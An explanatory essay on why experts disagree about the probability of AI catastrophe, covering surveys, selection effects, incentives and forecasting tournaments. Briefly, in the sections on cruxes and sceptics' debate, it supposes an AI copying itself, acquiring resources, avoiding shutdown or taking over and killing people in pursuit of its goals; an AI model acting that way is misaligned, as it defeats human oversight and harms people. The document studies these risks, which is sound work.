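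The experts' position can be consistent, though. Someone who thinks the climate is fragile has reason to expect severe damage both from warming and from a botched attempt to cool it. Someone who doesn't trust governments to cut emissions may not trust them to manage a layer of particles in the stratosphere for a century either. Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger also found that experts who expected severe damage in their own countries were more supportive of geoengineering, whereas a general factor of doom would have made them more opposed.

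Heninger proposes testing the idea by asking climate experts questions with little obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with one degree of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If experts who answered one question pessimistically tended to answer the others pessimistically too, that would suggest a general factor. He lists nine similar questions about AI, including how soon AGI will arrive, how hard it is to teach values to an AI and how hard it would be to enforce good rules for AI research. Many people's answers seem correlated to him, but he says he has no good evidence for this.

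That impression could arise without a general factor. If catastrophe requires several steps, anyone who puts its probability at 90% must give each step at least a 90% chance, given the earlier ones. People with very high estimates will therefore seem pessimistic about every step, even if estimates for the different steps are unrelated among researchers as a whole. They probably also write more about the subject than people who put the risk at 5%.

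Heninger checked three pairs of answers from the 2022 AI Impacts survey and saw no correlation. He wasn't sure whether this meant that machine-learning researchers had detailed models of the future or that they didn't even have a simple one. The check is weak evidence about pessimism because each pair included a question about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. A pessimist has no particular reason to expect it soon and, if anything, should expect it late if they doubt that research projects succeed.

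### Estimates across hazards

A better test is whether people who give AI a high probability of catastrophe also give high probabilities to unrelated dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that estimates in the 2022 tournament were "highly correlated across topics", and that people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons.

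A general factor of doom would produce this pattern, but so would a belief about the world that affects several estimates at once. Suppose two forecasters agree on the chance that, by 2100, there will be a crisis that could turn into a catastrophe: 10% for one involving AI, 6% for an engineered virus and 4% for nuclear weapons. They disagree about how often governments would fail to contain such a crisis. One thinks they would fail half the time, and the other thinks one time in 20.

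| Hazard | Chance of a crisis | Estimate if governments fail 50% of the time | Estimate if they fail 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Engineered virus | 6% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |

The first forecaster's estimates are ten times as high for every hazard, although the two may be equally cheerful. Other beliefs could have the same effect, such as beliefs about how easily a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation. The hazards can also cause one another, so a person who expects AI to help terrorists design viruses should raise their biological estimate as well as their AI estimate. Temperament could still play a part if gloomy people are more inclined to distrust governments.

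Another possible cause is that people use very small numbers differently, which would affect each person's estimates for every hazard. The tournament's estimates for natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and volcanoes, suggest that this matters. Humans have survived these hazards for about 300,000 years, so the chance that they cause extinction within 78 years must be tiny. Yet the yearly figures in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* imply that one in 20 of the non-zero answers was about 1% or higher, and that the highest was 50%. People sometimes say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Nine of the 159 answers were exactly zero.

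Estimates of natural risks can also help separate temperament from distrust of institutions. Someone who is pessimistic by nature should worry about asteroids as well as AI, while someone whose only unusual belief is that governments handle technology badly should not be unusually worried about asteroids. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, had thought experts might be more worried than superforecasters about everything. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says the two groups gave nearly identical estimates of extinction from natural causes, at about 0.004%. For nuclear extinction, experts estimated 0.5% and superforecasters 0.07%, and the gap for AI was similarly large in proportion.

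General gloominess among experts therefore explains the difference between the two groups poorly. It could still explain differences within each group, because two groups can have the same median even if their gloomiest members give high figures for everything. Natural hazards also have a long historical record, so temperament has less room to influence estimates of them than estimates of AI risk. A stronger test would compare each person's estimates for AI and asteroids, after correcting for how readily they give very small probabilities.

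The timing of people's fears is another reason to doubt that sceptics about AI are simply optimists. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they were much closer on whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years, counting large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. The median estimate was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics.

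## Professional role and selection

Surveys of AI experts rarely measure temperament, but several record where people work, how long they have been in the field and how much they have thought about the risks of AI. Estimates of catastrophe vary little with employer or seniority. People who lead AI safety work give far higher estimates than anyone else, though much of that gap could exist even if the work changed no one's mind.

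### Employer, seniority and prior thought

In the AI Impacts survey, academics and industry researchers both gave medians of 5% for human extinction and 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes, with medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" and 30% for "on balance good", compared with 10% and 25% among academics. Toxicologists in industry had differed more clearly from those in universities.

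Equal medians can hide differences between two groups, because so many people answer exactly 5%. If 45% of industry researchers and 25% of academics had given 10% or more, both medians could still have been 5%. "Industry" is also a broad label. Someone who speeds up recommendation software for a retailer and someone who trains the largest models at OpenAI would both count if they had published a paper at one of the six venues.

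Grace and colleagues report how the share of participants who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance varied with seniority. It was 57.8% in the whole sample, 59% among people with over 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with over 10,000. The share varied slightly more with time in the field. It was 54.4% among people with at least five years in their current field, 51.4% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. If about half the sample had at least five years, the share among the newer half would be about 61%, 13 points higher than among people with at least twenty years. Veterans may have seen too many AI predictions fail, or the field may recently have attracted people who take its dangers seriously. The measure is crude, though, because it treats answers of 5% and 90% as the same.

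People who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the issue gave a median of 9% for extinction, and those who had thought "little" or "very little" gave 5%. The gap is smaller than it seems because answers cluster at 5% and 10%. A median of 9% means that roughly half the group gave 10% or more, which is close to the share in the whole sample, so the people who had thought most were not far from the average participant. As with familiarity in Field's survey, people may also have thought more about the issue because they were already worried.

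A table in the same article's appendix seems to show a much larger effect of prior thought, but it contradicts the medians the article reports for the same question. Both sets of figures are below.

| Answer about HLMI | Thought little or very little | Thought a lot or a great deal |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
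| Share giving "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. The figures for "extremely good" clash in the same way in both columns. Swapping the columns would fix those two clashes, but the 71% would still be impossible, so a simple labelling mistake can't fully explain the problem.

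The shares don't fit the overall results either. By the table's shares, 34% of the 621 people who had thought little and 71% of the 1,113 who had thought a lot would have given "extremely bad" more than 10%, which comes to about 1,000 people. Only about 1,030 people in the whole sample of 2,704 gave it at least 10%. That would leave at most about 30 such answers among the 970 people in between, or 3%, far below the share in either of the other groups.

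This table appears to be the basis for the article's statement that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. That statement can't be relied on until someone recalculates the table from the answers AI Impacts put online. The extinction medians of 9% and 5% don't depend on the table.

### Economists, company staff and policy researchers

Everyone in the AI Impacts survey publishes AI research. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, also includes economists and policy researchers. Its members answer five or six questions a month. The questions usually have fixed rules for deciding later who was right, and the organisers pay prizes for accuracy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three rounds. The 339 experts who took part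 were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of professions on every forecast in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 20. They conclude that the four professions expect much the same future, contrary to the popular idea that economists doubt AI and company staff are too enthusiastic about it.

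The comparisons aren't independent, which makes the excess of 32 over 20 less notable. An economist who expects few driverless taxis in 2027 will probably expect few in 2030 too, so significant results tend to cluster. The groups are also small. A comparison of 76 company employees with 68 economists has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation, and would usually miss anything much smaller. Still, profession can't explain much of the disagreement. A quarter of the experts thought that generative AI would assist with 9% of American work hours or less in 2030, another quarter said 30% or more, and the professions barely differed.

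*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* similarly found that academic economists, AI company employees and policy researchers all had a median forecast of 2.5% a year for American economic growth.

These forecasts concern progress and growth. In the ninth round, between May 19 and June 10, 2026, LEAP's members estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This definition of catastrophe differs from the one in the AI Impacts survey because it includes some 800 million deaths even if humanity recovers, and excludes a permanent loss of control without mass deaths.

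The ninth-round summary reports the experts as one group, so it doesn't compare economists with company staff. But its figures limit how much professions could differ just because they expect different rates of progress. Suppose someone accepts the median risk estimates of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, and ignores anything in between. Her overall estimate is 3.6% if she thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, 7.6% if she thinks it has a 70% chance, and only 10% if she is certain of it. Anyone who arrives at 25% or 50% must also think rapid progress is more dangerous than the median expert does.

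### The leaders of AI safety work

Many leaders of AI safety work do give such estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers share their answers, which had a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

The median is five times the one in the AI Impacts survey, but the attendees' question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered virus would also count. Attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. The attendees also answered more than two years after the AI Impacts survey, and AI had advanced a lot by then. But their question had a deadline of 2100, which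 should have made their answers lower, because the general AI Impacts question had no deadline.

The gap also depends on the choice of average. The attendees' mean was only about twice the AI Impacts mean of 16.2%, so the large difference is between the estimates of typical members of the two groups.

The attendees' estimates varied widely despite their shared role. The middle half ranged from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, but the correlation between expected date and estimate was −0.25, so timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

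Field's much smaller survey also found that safety researchers' views were far from everyone else's, while academics and industry staff held similar views. If role matters, the distinction that matters is whether someone works on AI's dangers.

### How selection can produce the gap

In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers who haven't yet chosen a speciality, 100 put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and the other 900 put it at 3%. The more worried group has a strong reason to work on preventing catastrophe, so 30% of them go into safety research, compared with only 1% of the others.

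| Group | Believe 25% | Believe 3% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 30 | 9 | 19.9% |
| Everyone else | 70 | 891 | 4.6% |
| Whole field | 100 | 900 | 5.2% |

Safety researchers now put the probability of AI catastrophe at about 20% on average, and everyone else at 4.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. The gap comes from who went into safety research, not from safety work making people gloomy or other jobs making them complacent.

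Most of the worried researchers in the example (70 of 100) don't work in safety. They build chips or teach, and their estimates have little effect on the average outside safety because the other 891 people in that group far outnumber them. Someone who interviewed 39 safety researchers and 39 others, believing the sample was balanced, would get an average estimate of 12.3%, more than twice the average for the whole field.

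The result would hold even if people sorted themselves less strictly. It depends on the ratio between the two entry rates, which is 30 to 1 here. The field starts with one worried researcher for every nine unworried ones, so multiplying by 30 gives 30 worried safety researchers for every nine unworried ones. If worried people were only five times as likely to enter, there would be five worried safety researchers for every nine unworried ones. Safety researchers' average estimate would then be about 11%, still more than twice the average for the field.

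Now suppose the job does change minds, and the nine safety researchers who estimated 3% raise their estimates to 10% after a few years among worried colleagues. The average among safety researchers rises from 19.9% to 21.5%. No ordinary survey could detect a change that small, even though everyone the job could have persuaded has more than tripled their estimate.

### Selection, socialisation and incentives

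The drift in the last example is socialisation, in which people take on the views of those they work with. They hear the same arguments at lunch, read the same papers and learn which opinions sound naive. Incentives are a third possible cause of differences between roles. A person whose salary, shares or reputation depends on AI may find it easier to believe, or to say, that AI is safe. Safety researchers have the opposite incentive, because their grants depend on there being a danger to study.

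All three can produce the same gap between roles at a given time, but they differ in how a person's estimate should change over a career.

| Explanation | On joining | While in the job | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Already differs from outsiders' estimates | Doesn't change because of the job | Doesn't change |
| Socialisation | Resembles outsiders' estimates | Moves toward colleagues' estimates | Fades slowly, if at all |
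| Incentives | Shifts once the person has something to gain or lose | Rises or falls with the stake, more in public than in private | Returns toward the earlier estimate |

Testing these predictions requires following the same people as they change jobs. LEAP's design would allow that, since its organisers return to the same experts and repeat some questions. In one repeated question, members rate AI's impact on society by 2040 on a scale that runs up to level 10, equivalent to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that after nine months 74% of participants were within one level of their first forecast. Such stability fits selection better than socialisation, but nine months is short, and most of these people presumably stayed in the same job. Asking them for a catastrophe estimate every year and recording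 each change of employer would be far more informative.

The AI Impacts results count somewhat against the simple incentive explanation that working for a company makes people give low estimates. Industry researchers gave the same median estimate as academics. They also knew the results would be anonymous, so few could have been protecting an employer's reputation. But a researcher at a retailer or a bank may gain very little from people believing advanced AI is safe. A better test would look at people whose savings consist of shares in a company building it.

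Departures are hard to interpret because they can reflect incentives, selection or both. Jacob Coxon went public with his alarm as he resigned from Anthropic. Leaving may have freed him to speak, which would be an effect of incentives. But selection can happen when people leave a company as well as when they join, since those who become alarmed may be the ones who leave. If so, average alarm among the remaining staff would fall even if none of them became less alarmed.

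### People who build AI and give high estimates

In its chart of published estimates, Simon Fraser University marks leaders and co-founders of frontier AI companies as having a conflict of interest. It describes the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. The obvious effect of such a conflict would be to lower their estimates of the risk.

Some people who build AI give high estimates of the probability of catastrophe, including Dario Amodei and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on a campaign site, collects similar comments from other prominent AI scientists and engineers. Its editors were looking for worried people, so the collection is evidence that worried builders exist, but not that they are common.

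Selection can plausibly explain the estimates of people who work for or fund AI companies. A person who thinks AI will never be very capable has little reason to join a company that is trying to build superintelligence, whereas someone who thinks superintelligence would be both dangerous and impossible to stop might join because they want careful people to build it first. Such a company could therefore attract unusually hopeful people, unusually frightened people, and some who are both. Funders may self-select similarly. An investor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% may back a company because its founders share that worry, in which case the estimate led to the investment.

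If socialisation raises estimates, they should be high in companies where colleagues often discuss extinction, and they should differ more between companies than between industry and academia. The AI Impacts comparison can't detect this because it groups all of industry together. Companies that recruit from circles already worried about extinction would also have different estimates, but from the start. To tell the two explanations apart, an employer would have to ask new staff for an estimate in their first week and again two years later.

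Another, more cynical explanation is that executives gain from talking about doom. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, the warning may attract recruits who care about safety, and strict regulation may hurt smaller rivals more. Any of this could be true of a particular executive. But if low and high estimates both count as evidence of self-interest, no estimate could count against the theory. Testing it requires predictions made in advance. For example, if high estimates are marketing, executives should give higher figures on stage than in an anonymous survey, and engineers who never speak to customers or regulators should give lower figures than their bosses.

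Estimates from people with money on both sides are even harder to correct for bias. An employee who owns shares in an AI company and plans to donate most of them to safety research gains if AI is profitable and will look wise if it is dangerous. We can't use a simple rule about incentives to decide whether to adjust that person's estimate up or down.

### Who answers the surveys

Selection also occurs when people decide whether to reply to a survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked for this using public information about 369 participants and 589 non-participants. Industry researchers were 61% as common among participants as among non-participants, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

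These imbalances shouldn't change the catastrophe estimate much. Industry and academic researchers had the same median, so more replies from industry would make little difference. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median for extinction (10%), so the shortage of respondents in Asia may have lowered the overall figures slightly. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, which has the opposite effect, but they made up only about one in ten of either group.

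A check of this kind can't cover opinions, which aren't public for most researchers. If *r* is a person's probability of responding and *y* is their estimate, the average among respondents is

average among respondents = true average + Cov(r, y) / average r

If people with high estimates are more likely to respond, the results are biased upward, and a low response rate makes this bias larger because calculating it involves dividing by the average *r*. A low response rate alone does not cause bias. On the general extinction question, 47% of participants gave an estimate of at least 10%. If people with such estimates were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be 31%.

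A similar tendency appeared in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Murphy and colleagues note that experts in theoretical AI were both more likely to respond to that survey and more likely to be concerned about AI's negative effects.

Grace and colleagues reply that only 10.3% of their participants had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so people with a cause to promote can't have been a large part of the sample. But the faulty appendix table lists 1,113 people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", which would be about 40% of participants. If that count is right, far more than 10.3% of participants had a strong interest in the subject.

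The invitation emails were neutrally worded, but they linked to previous surveys and gave some of the researchers' names and affiliations. Those surveys had attracted a lot of press, so recipients could easily have guessed that extinction would come up.

An imbalance is more visible in LEAP, where 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of the people invited. Employees of leading AI companies made up 8% of respondents, compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues count anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophic risks as having a tie to effective altruism, so the overrepresentation of people with such ties partly reflects professional role.

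They corrected for it by giving the overrepresented people less weight, and the main results hardly changed. But those results concerned AI progress, on which worried and unworried experts may agree. If experts with such ties put the probability of catastrophe at 20% on average and the others put it at 4%, the overall average would be 8.5% with the first group making up 28% of the panel, and 6.2% with it making up 14%.

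Weighting also assumes that the people who replied think like those in the same group who didn't. About 3.5% of the industry staff on LEAP's recruitment list took part, compared with 11% of the policy researchers. Selection can hide differences between professions as well as create them. Members typically spend 44 minutes on each monthly round, and if the only economists willing to do that are those who already take AI seriously, they will agree with the company staff on the panel whatever most economists believe.

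The meeting of safety leaders drew a stronger version of the same complaint. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them essays by the most prominent of those people, polled them, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that a meeting on existential risk selects people who worry about it, but said that attendees' votes had decided which essays became prominent and that many people had probably answered the questions before reading any. The critic was mainly concerned with the attendees' views on where money and effort should go. A week of reading is less likely to have changed their probability estimates, since most of them had been thinking about the question for years.

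## What forecasting tournaments show about persistent disagreement

Two experts can give very different catastrophe estimates because they know different things. One may know more about how AI systems come to pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and the other about how often predictions of technological upheaval have failed. If that is the only reason they disagree, they should reach the same estimate once they have shared what they know. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a strict version of this claim. If two people start from the same probability, each update it correctly on what they learn, and their estimates become common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal.

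People who start from different probabilities need not end up agreeing. This is easiest to see in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. New evidence multiplies a person's odds on catastrophe by how many times likelier that evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben both start at odds of 1 to 9, or 10%. Ana's reading multiplies her odds by 4, raising her probability to 31%, and Ben's separate reading divides his odds by 3, lowering his probability to 3.6%. Once they share what they have read, both have odds of 4 to 27, or 13%.

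If Ben had started at 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, the same exchange would leave Ana at 13% and Ben at 0.13%. Her odds would still be 111 times his, as they were before they read anything, because shared evidence multiplies both their odds by the same number. People who still disagree after sharing their evidence must therefore differ in where they started, in how they weigh the evidence, or in how much they believe each other, and temperament could affect any of these.

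### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and the rest were specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Each team of superforecasters then merged with a team of specialists, and the members argued and forecast again. Finally, participants saw other teams' forecasts and discussions and could revise their own forecasts once more.

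The tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive arguments, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Accuracy about human extinction is hard to reward because no forecaster would be alive to be paid if it happened. For such questions, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring, which means scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements. The tournament used this method for its long-run questions. Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to understand the other side but not to agree with it, because a forecaster who privately believes the risk is 20% can still correctly predict that superforecasters will say 0.4%.

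The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. These figures are imprecise. If the superforecasters' answers varied as widely as all participants' answers did, the 95% confidence interval for their extinction median, which comes from about 85 people, would be very roughly 0.1% to 1%. Only some of the specialists worked on AI, so the AI experts' 3% is probably even less certain.

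Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

The debate may not have been good enough to test the theory, though. AI was one of many subjects, and one participant, Damien Laird, noticed that teams exchanged fewer messages as the months passed. Another, Peter McCluskey, admitted having mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, and being unprepared to explain why they were wrong. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about extinction from AI.

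### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to address these objections. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

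The organisers chose people who disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their forecasts well. The 11 worried participants were researchers who worked on AI safety or knew AI well, and the organisers expected them to give estimates above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of them. Recruitment therefore determined the size of the starting gap, but not what happened to it over the eight weeks.

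The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each person had a call with someone from the other group in which the two had to summarise each other's views. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a collapse by 2100. A collapse had to keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A takeover that left billions of people alive and prosperous would not count.

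| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the two groups' medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the worried group lowered its estimates. The ratio between their odds fell from about 333 to about 208. To meet halfway in odds, both groups would have had to move to about 1.8%.

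Even this small movement owed a lot to outside events. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to respond. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three cited the policy response, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

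Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap, since each group could afterwards list most of the other's best arguments, although the sceptics' summary left out an important one. Sceptics tended to think of extinction as the end of a long chain of events that must all happen, whereas some worried participants thought survival required a series of steps to all succeed. These two views can lead to very different probabilities even when no single estimate sounds extreme. If catastrophe takes five steps, each with a 30% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.24%. If survival takes four steps, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the probability of catastrophe is 59%.

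### Questions that could narrow the gap

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, events whose outcome would change people's estimates, and most of those they tested would be settled by 2030. The crux that would most reduce disagreement between sceptics and worried participants was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. For a typical sceptic and worried participant, with estimates 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by only about one point on average.

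Most of that narrowing would come from the worried participant lowering their estimate if METR found nothing. The median sceptic gave a positive finding a 1% chance, but it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. That multiplies the odds by ten, whereas eight weeks of argument had multiplied them by 1.2. Sceptics therefore seem more open to being persuaded by a demonstration than by argument.

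The small effect of each crux is also partly due to arithmetic. A person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to holding an estimate of 1% or more by 2030, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. A confident sceptic will therefore expect most near-term news to change their estimate little, whatever the reason for their confidence.

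The groups differed more clearly in their beliefs about the more distant future, although both thought AI would probably become powerful. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and societies that might choose not to deploy AI widely.

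The two groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over a thousand years but disagreed about when it was likely to happen.

| When severe harm occurs | Worried | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

Sceptical and worried participants also disagreed about whether a powerful AI would have any reason to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that goals requiring human extinction are a tiny fraction of all possible goals. One sceptic, whom the organisers called Blake, pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but nobody hunts down every cockroach on Earth. Worried participants replied that an AI could kill everyone without wanting people dead, because almost any large project uses land, energy and materials that humans depend on, and people who resisted would be in the way. The sceptics accepted that this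 was possible but thought the arguments didn't show it was likely.

### What the two sides made of each other

Blake, one of the few participants to criticise the other side's psychology directly, thought the worried group had a "bias towards catastrophe" and spent too much time in like-minded circles "gaming out doom-loop scenarios". The worried participants mostly commented on reasoning in the published remarks. One of them, Wesley, thought past cases were a poor guide to something as new as advanced AI. Blake also made the harshest remark about the sceptics, criticising their "smug dismissiveness", but seems to have written it in character after being asked for the worried side's best arguments.

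Relations between the two groups were reasonably good. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one said they were dissatisfied. Six of the worried participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied.

People can be satisfied with others without trusting their judgement. Participants said how their estimates would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs by 2030. The median worried participant would drop from 25% to 6%, a much larger cut than the researchers', while the median sceptic would not change. One sceptic, Gus, explained that people who think so differently from him don't convince him now, and would not necessarily convince him by changing their minds.

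Sceptics gave more weight to superforecasters. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction rose to at least 5%, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind by people they trust as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared. The social divide between the camps predates the collaboration. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

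### An audience at Harvard

People who are new to the subject seem to change their minds more easily. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes for questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

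The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Participants answered in bands such as 40–60%, so the median could only move by whole bands. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of participants stayed in the same band. Participants also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers.

Both the audience and the setting limit what the study can show about persuasion. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unlikely to be typical, and their median estimate before the talk was ten times the median in the AI Impacts survey. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. Some attendees may have felt they ought to give a higher answer after listening to Soares, who also co-wrote the study.

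The differences within the audience are more informative than the overall rise. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% moved up and none moved down. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% moved up. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. One would expect this pattern if people are persuaded mainly by arguments that are new to them. It also fits with Field's reading experiment, in which short texts had no detectable effect on AI researchers, although that experiment was too small to rule out an effect.

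But attendees who already knew the arguments well arrived with estimates no higher than the newcomers'. If learning the arguments raised estimates permanently, theirs should have been higher. The effect of a talk may fade after a few weeks, or the newcomers who chose to attend may already have been unusually worried, which would hide an effect of earlier learning. Kestin and Soares surveyed people only just before and just after the event, so their results can't separate these explanations.

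### Whose forecasts came true

Forecasters' track records might settle disputes that argument cannot. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found that superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public.

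Both groups were too cautious in their forecasts about AI itself, superforecasters much more so. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover tests of AI models on mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
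| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists' probabilities were between 2.2 and 3.7 times the superforecasters' on the four tests. All four depend heavily on how fast language models improved, and if they amount to a single test, the evidence favours the specialists by a factor of only about three. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood AI better if the tests were independent.

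The climate questions are another reason for caution. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median specialist had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Specialists also overestimated by more than superforecasters how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which led to smaller errors on AI but larger ones on climate technology. The specialists in the two fields were probably different people, but this pattern is consistent with experts tending to expect rapid progress in whatever they study.

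Near-term accuracy in general did not predict estimates of extinction. Participants' accuracy scores had close to zero correlation with their estimates of each of various long-term risks. A weak link could exist, because a sample of 169 people is too small to reliably detect a correlation much below 0.15, and 38 questions measure skill imperfectly. Still, these scores can't show whether the 0.38% or the 3% estimate is nearer the truth.

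Such scores might be a poor guide to extinction risk even if the correlation were stronger. Individual forecasters did worse than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended current trends. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur, so they rewarded assuming that the world usually carries on as before. The two sides disagree about whether that assumption holds for advanced AI, and 38 questions about the years up to 2025 can't settle the dispute.

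Accuracy about AI progress seems more relevant, but how relevant depends on why an estimate is low. A mathematics result gives someone strong reason to revise an estimate of 0.12% if they chose it because they think dangerous AI is centuries away, but little reason if they think advanced AI probably won't want to kill people or couldn't find them all. If everything the median sceptic in the collaboration expected by 2200 happened by 2100, the estimate of severe harm this century would rise from 7.6% to about 20%.

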